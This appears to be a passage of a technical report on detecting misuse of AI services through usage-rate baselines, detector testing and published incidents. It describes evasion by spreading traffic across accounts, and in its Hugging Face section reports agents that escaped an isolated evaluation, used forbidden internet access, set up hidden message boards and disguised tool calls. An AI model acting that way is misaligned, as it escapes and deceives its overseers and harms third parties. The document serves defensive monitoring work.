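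In a rough calculation for two normal batches, the variance of the squared MMD has three parts in the ratio 2 : 2 : 4, which come from random variation in the tested window, random variation in the reference batch, and the interaction between the two. Averaging over L reference batches divides the last two parts by L, so the variance falls from 8 units to 2 + 6/L. With L = 20, the variance is 2.3 and the standard deviation is 54% of its original size. If the scores were Gaussian, the 95th percentile of the single comparisons would be 3.1 of these smaller standard deviations above the mean, and normal windows would exceed it with their averaged scores about 0.1% of the time. The true scores have a longer upper tail, so the actual rate would be somewhat higher.

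Liu and colleagues' results support this explanation, although they do not give it themselves. The false-alarm rate was 5.3% with one reference batch per window, close to the intended 5%, but only 0.3% with five.

The low false-alarm rate is useful, but it is a side effect of the mismatch that the operator did not choose. To set the rate deliberately, the operator should calculate calibration scores the same way as test scores, by averaging each held-out normal window's score over 20 reference batches. The 95th percentile of those scores would be a lower threshold, so it would detect more of the diluted attacks but also raise more false alarms. In the test on five pairs, moving the existing threshold to the 90th percentile raised detection at a 5% share from 74.4% to 83.6% and false alarms from zero to 1.6%.

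### Which adversaries a rate baseline constrains

A rate baseline limits adversaries who need many requests. If an account normally sends 40 requests an hour around the clock and the operator reviews it before its working baseline passes 60, an adversary can add a sustained average of at most 20 requests an hour, or 480 a day, without a review. An adversary who needs a million requests therefore needs more than 2,000 account-days. This makes bulk extraction and the resale of stolen access more expensive, and the extra accounts give the operator more chances to find a link between them. The same limits easily catch a runaway agent, which doesn't try to evade them.

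The limits are weaker if the adversary opened the account, because the operator can then compare it only with similar customers' accounts, and an abuser's heavy use may resemble a legitimate customer's. Pooling doesn't help if the operator can't discover that the accounts are linked.

A rate baseline misses abuse that needs no extra volume, such as the employee's fraudulent emails or a single harmful tool call. Testing the content of whole windows helps with the emails if they make up enough of the traffic. It does little to catch the single call, which is one of 1,500 requests in a window, or 0.07%. Detection was already unreliable at 5%. To catch that call, the operator needs to check each request or tool call individually.

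## Testing the detector on replayed traffic and past incidents

Before relying on a detector, an operator can run it on old logs as if the events were arriving live. This replay shows how many alerts ordinary traffic triggers. Adding simulated abuse to the same logs shows how large an attack must be before the detector finds it. Past incidents provide a rougher check because the companies involved have published few of the counts a replay needs.

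### Replay and injection

The test has five steps:

1. Split the log by time. For example, fit the baseline on the first 12 weeks, choose its settings on the next four, set the threshold on the four after that, and save the last four for the test.
2. Replay the test weeks hour by hour. The software forecasts each hour from earlier entries only, scores it, and updates the baseline as it would in service.
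3. Count the alerts per day and review a sample of them, because some may be real abuse.
4. Add extra requests of known size and duration to randomly chosen accounts, and replay the weeks again.
5. Plot the share of these additions that the detector finds, and how long it takes, against their size.

For 100,000 accounts and a budget of 48 false alerts a day, four test weeks should produce about 1,340 false alerts. Because false alerts cluster on holidays and during outages, the analyst should estimate the error in the measured rate by resampling whole days.

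A small number of tests can't confirm a very low false-alarm rate. If n independent tests produce no false alarms, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/n. Four weeks of hourly tests on one account, or 672 tests, can therefore show only that the rate is below about one in 224. They can't confirm a rate as low as one in 50,000.

The extra requests have to enter the log before the baseline updates. If the analyst adds them to the scores afterwards, an adaptive baseline can't adapt to the thief's traffic, and the test overstates how well the detector works.

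The table shows a detection curve for the 40-request account under the LGCP with a log-rate standard deviation of 0.3 and its threshold of 139. The delays are calculated for a frozen baseline and independent hours, so they are too short for a baseline that adapts.

| Extra requests per hour | Chance of an alert in one hour | Average hours to first alert |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2% | 57 |
| 80 | 13% | 8 |
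| 100 | 51% | 2 |
| 120 | 90% | 1.1 |

The detector has a 50% chance of detecting a one-hour excess of about 100 requests, or 2.5 times the account's normal traffic. The chance of detection also depends on how long the excess lasts. An excess of 60 requests an hour for eight hours has about a 13% chance of causing an alert.

With 200 additions of each size, a measured detection rate of 50% has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. An analyst comparing two detectors should add the same requests to the same accounts and hours for both, so that neither has the advantage of being tested on quieter hours by chance.

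### Scores that flatter a detector

A random split assigns hours to the training and test sets without regard to date, so the model fills gaps between hours it has already seen instead of forecasting. Suppose the 40-request account's log rate has a length-scale of six hours. The LGCP predicts an hour's count with a standard deviation of 8.9 from the previous hour's count alone, but 7.7 if it also has the next hour's count.

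Growth causes a larger error. A random split puts hours from every week into the training data, so the model never has to forecast the growth that makes a live baseline fail.

Accuracy, the share of accounts that the detector classifies correctly, is misleading when abuse is rare. In the earlier example with 10 abusive accounts among 100,000, the detector found eight and raised 100 false alerts. Its accuracy was 99.90%, which is lower than the 99.99% a program would score if it never raised an alert.

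The AUC doesn't depend on how common abuse is, but it includes thresholds that no operator would use. A detector can have a high AUC and still detect little abuse when limited to one false alarm per 50,000 tests. The detection rate at the permitted number of alerts per day is more informative.

Research on time series often uses "point-adjusted" scores, in which every moment of a labelled anomaly counts as detected if the detector flags any moment within it. Suppose a log of 1,000 hours contains one anomaly that lasts 100 hours, and a detector raises alerts at random in 5% of hours. It will almost certainly flag at least one hour of the anomaly, so after point adjustment it has 100 correct hours and about 45 false ones. Its F1 score, which combines the share of alerts that are correct with the share of anomalous hours found, is then 0.82, compared with 0.07 without the adjustment.

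An analyst can avoid this by counting each incident once, recording the delay before its first alert, and reporting false alerts per day separately.

### Sensitivity and coverage

Injected requests measure sensitivity, the chance of detecting an excess of a given size. Coverage is the share of real misuse that the detector finds, and it also depends on what abusers do:

coverage = Σ (share of misuse of type k) × (chance of detecting type k).

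Suppose half of real misuse adds no requests, 30% adds 60 in one hour, and 20% adds 120 in one hour. Based on the table above, the detector would catch about 19% of all misuse, even though it catches 90% of the largest attacks. These shares are invented, and an operator rarely knows the real ones.

The analyst also chooses the pattern of the injected traffic. Spreading extra requests evenly favors a detector that counts by the hour. Copying real bursts from other accounts makes the test harder and more realistic, but it can't include kinds of abuse nobody has thought of.

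### Tests on AI agents

Most published tests on agents measure whether a monitor notices a failure. The survey *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei et al., 2026) defines an anomaly as an event that disrupts a task or prevents its effective completion. Its categories include faulty reasoning, failed tool calls and wrong decisions about when to stop, as well as security violations such as unauthorized tool use. A rate baseline could detect some of these failures, such as agents flooding each other with messages or delegating work endlessly. But an agent that competently writes fraudulent emails does not fit the definition, because it completes its task.

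*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, October 2026) studies agents that fail silently, leaving a task unfinished without causing an error. The agents served simulated airline and retail customers. The monitor reads an agent's activations, the numbers the model computes internally at each step. It learns the mean and spread of these numbers from successful runs only, then scores a new run by its most unusual step.

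On 660 runs, of which 64 were successful, the monitor reached an AUC of 0.787. Transcript length alone reached 0.640, and step count reached 0.716. Step count, the closest of these to a rate baseline, worked much better on airline tasks (0.769) than on retail tasks (0.585). Failed runs had longer transcripts than successful runs on airline tasks, but slightly shorter ones on retail tasks. An operator who monitors agents by counts should therefore set separate limits for each kind of task and check for low counts as well as high ones.

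Much of the monitor's success came from runs with visible signs of trouble. On a subset without tool errors, its AUC was 0.624. Accuracy is also a useless measure for this test because so many runs failed that a program calling every run a failure would be right 90% of the time. A language model acting as judge called 99% of runs failures, and the probabilities it gave for those verdicts ranked runs no better than chance. Naagarajan and Streif cite work by Laksh Advani in which none of five such judges, with five prompting strategies, exceeded an AUC of 0.65 on a related benchmark.

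Failures are rarer in a useful product than in this test, so most alerts there would be false. Naagarajan and Streif calculate that a monitor with a 10% false-positive rate would be correct in 25% of its alerts if 5% of runs failed, and in 6% if 1% failed. Both figures imply that the monitor finds about 63% of failures. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using the monitor to rank runs for human review.

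They also tested methods for identifying the step at which a run went wrong. On the groups where agents mostly gave up, always choosing the last step, without reading anything in the run, was right 67% to 96% of the time, because the labels usually put the failure where the agent stopped. Tests of usage baselines need a similarly simple rule for comparison, such as a fixed hourly limit, to show how much the fitted model adds.

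Replacing the model that played the customer also reduced the AUC from 0.805 to 0.547 for a monitor that compared transcripts by meaning. The activation monitor's score hardly changed. When an operator tests a text-based detector on simulated users, the score may therefore depend partly on the model that simulates them.

These results don't transfer to misuse. A thief's run can also succeed, so an operator who trusts successful runs could add abuse to the reference. The extraction study by Liu and colleagues tested a form of misuse, but it used the content of queries rather than their timing.

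### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

Published incidents are a selected sample, because someone had to detect them first and companies publish only some of what they find. Malpedia, a catalogue of research on malicious software, lists 37 group labels under an Anthropic misuse report from September 2026.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) covers an older case but has the clearest description of request rates. A group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002, and believes was Chinese state-sponsored, used Claude Code against roughly 30 organizations and broke into a handful.

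Anthropic analyzed request volumes, tempo and patterns of activity, but doesn't list the log fields it used. At its peak, the operation made thousands of requests, at sustained rates of several operations per second. Anthropic first published the rate as thousands of requests per second and corrected it the next day, so the figure needs care. The model also took in far more data than it wrote, which Anthropic interprets as a sign that it was analyzing stolen information.

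At two requests a second, or 7,200 an hour, the 40-request account would pass the LGCP threshold of 139 in little more than a minute. Spreading the same traffic evenly over 100 such accounts would add 72 requests an hour to each, and fewer than 13% of those account-hours would trigger an alert. Anthropic doesn't give the number of accounts or their earlier usage, so nobody outside the company can tell which case is closer to what happened.

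According to Anthropic's report, the attack's persistence eventually triggered detection. This is consistent with a method that accumulates evidence, such as a CUSUM, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the trigger was based on the number of requests or their content. The company detected the activity in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts. The report doesn't say when the attack began, so the delay before detection is unknown.

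The operators divided the work into tasks that each looked legitimate in isolation, and claimed to be running defensive security tests. This let them avoid detection long enough to launch the campaign. Afterwards, Anthropic improved its classifiers for cyber misuse and began building prototypes for detecting autonomous attacks earlier.

### Distillation through fraudulent accounts

Distillation means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

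The fraudulent accounts averaged only about 670 exchanges each. An ordinary customer making 40 requests an hour would send that many in about 17 hours. If the fraudulent accounts had spread their traffic evenly over 30 days, each would have averaged less than one exchange an hour. Real accounts surely differed in how much they sent, but judging by the average, many could have stayed below any reasonable hourly limit.

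VPNCentral's *Anthropic Exposes Chinese AI Labs' Claude Distillation Attacks with 16M+ Exchanges*, a second-hand report, attributes 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. It says the accounts mixed distillation with legitimate requests. Internet addresses, payment patterns and information about individual researchers helped identify who was responsible. MiniMax's traffic moved to new Claude versions within 24 hours.

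Many customers try a new model on its first day, so to tell whether a simultaneous switch by thousands of accounts is unusual, the operator would have to compare them with other accounts after the same release. Counting new accounts per payment card or network might reveal this kind of campaign earlier than counting requests, because the campaign needs many accounts but little traffic from each.

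These totals are useful for choosing the size of an injected attack. They can't be used to measure detection delay because they don't show how long the campaigns ran before the first alarm or what raised it.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on hacking tasks in an environment meant to be isolated from the internet. The agents got out and breached Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets, between July 11 and July 13. No human attacker was involved. OpenAI's incident report, published in August, describes several earlier signals.

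| Date in 2026 | Signal at OpenAI | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | A team saw an agent using an unsanctioned message board, and forbidden internet access | The report describes none |
| June 27 | A security tool flagged scanning of the internal network | Staff traced it to a hacking evaluation and advised that the run need not stop |
| July 5 | An alert followed an outage that heavy agent activity had caused late on July 4 | Staff took the affected service offline and restricted access; evaluations resumed on July 7 |
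| July 19 | A security tool flagged unusual calls related to identities and permissions | Staff stopped the evaluations and found a link to Hugging Face on July 20 |

The July 19 alert came eight days after the breach began and six days after it ended. But the June 27 alert came two weeks before the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed or failed to act on several warnings. A replay that counted only alerts would count the June 27 alert as a success, so an operator should also run drills that measure how long someone takes to stop the activity after an alert.

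The clearest measure of volume comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which studied the messages that agents left for each other in a shared software package service. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between the evening of July 8 and the end of July 13, or roughly 560 an hour. Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand in total. The hourly rate peaked on July 11, when the attack on Hugging Face began.

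A baseline for writes to that service might well have raised an alert on the first evening, since agents were supposed to use it to install packages. OpenAI's report doesn't give the normal number of writes, so this remains a guess. Three details would have made the baseline harder to build:

- Many workloads shared one credential until early July, so a baseline for each credential would have combined many agents into a single account.
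- Agents had been leaving messages since May 12, which would have contaminated a baseline fitted to June.
- OpenAI rebuilt the service on July 6. The new version had less than three days of history when agents set up another message board.

The logs also have limits as test data. Wijk and colleagues had to reconstruct the message times, and their data omit a small part of the activity. They found that agents had disguised some tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts examined, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders or monitors ultimately receive. Replacing one recorded command with another would affect a detector that reads commands more than one that counts them.

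OpenAI also claims that its current monitor, which reads the agents' written reasoning, would have paged staff more than a day before the breach. The company expanded its monitoring after the incident, so this was not a test on an unseen incident. The report gives no false-alarm rate for the monitor either.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion separately. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that a language model sorted security signals in an anomaly-detection pipeline, and that a correlation between those signals led to the detection. The company doesn't state how long detection took. The intruders moved through its systems over a weekend, and Hugging Face later improved its alerting so that serious signals reach a responder within minutes on any day.

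The published action counts show the timing of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, but an analyst can't replay them as if they were the company's traffic. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives 3,779 actions for July 9, 1,135 for July 10, 7,677 for July 11 (an average of 320 an hour), 3,892 for July 12 and 1,130 for July 13. The company reconstructed these actions from the agent's own logs on a code sandbox, according to its statement quoted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face's monitoring software would have recorded a different set of events.

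### The missing test of an LGCP

Nobody appears to have published a test of an LGCP on AI usage logs. A replay needs hourly counts for both the affected accounts and ordinary ones, which the incident reports don't provide. An analyst could do the replayed-traffic half of the test with the year-long trace from Nixon and colleagues. It contains every request rather than a sample, so the analyst could reconstruct each user's hourly counts.

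An analyst could fit the models on April to September 2025, set thresholds on October to December, and test on January to April 2026. This split would include real changes in traffic, because over the year the number of models in use each day rose from fewer than 100 to more than 400 and then fell back, and chat requests displaced an older type of request. The analyst should use only the fitting period to choose which users to include, because choosing those who stayed active all year would rely on data from after that period.

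Suppose 10,000 users are active enough for hourly baselines. The test period of about 100 days would give 24 million hourly tests. At one false alarm per 50,000 tests, that is about 480 false alerts. At the speed Solin and colleagues reported for their filter, processing a year of hourly counts for all these users would take about three hours, plus the time to choose the hyperparameters.

The analyst should compare the LGCP with a seasonal negative binomial regression and a rolling average, with each tuned on the October-to-December data to produce the same number of alerts per day. The analyst would then add excesses of several sizes that last one hour, eight hours and one week. The week-long excesses are the most important test of the LGCP, because its forecasts may adapt to them. Testing on a separate group of users who joined after September would show how well each model handles accounts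 without history.

The trace also records how many input tokens the system had already processed and stored. A long match with a recent request suggests that the new one continues the same conversation or agent run, although some unrelated requests also match because they share a standard opening. Grouping requests this way would let the analyst compare baselines for individual calls with rough baselines for sessions.

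The trace has no labels for misuse, so some alerts on the original traffic could be correct, and the measured false-alarm rate is therefore an upper limit. The trace also lacks refusals and tool calls, and some of its users may be services that pass on requests from many people. The test could show whether an LGCP finds smaller excesses than simpler models do, but not how much real abuse it would catch. An operator with confirmed abuse cases could replay them through the same software and publish the detection rates and delays without releasing its customers' logs.
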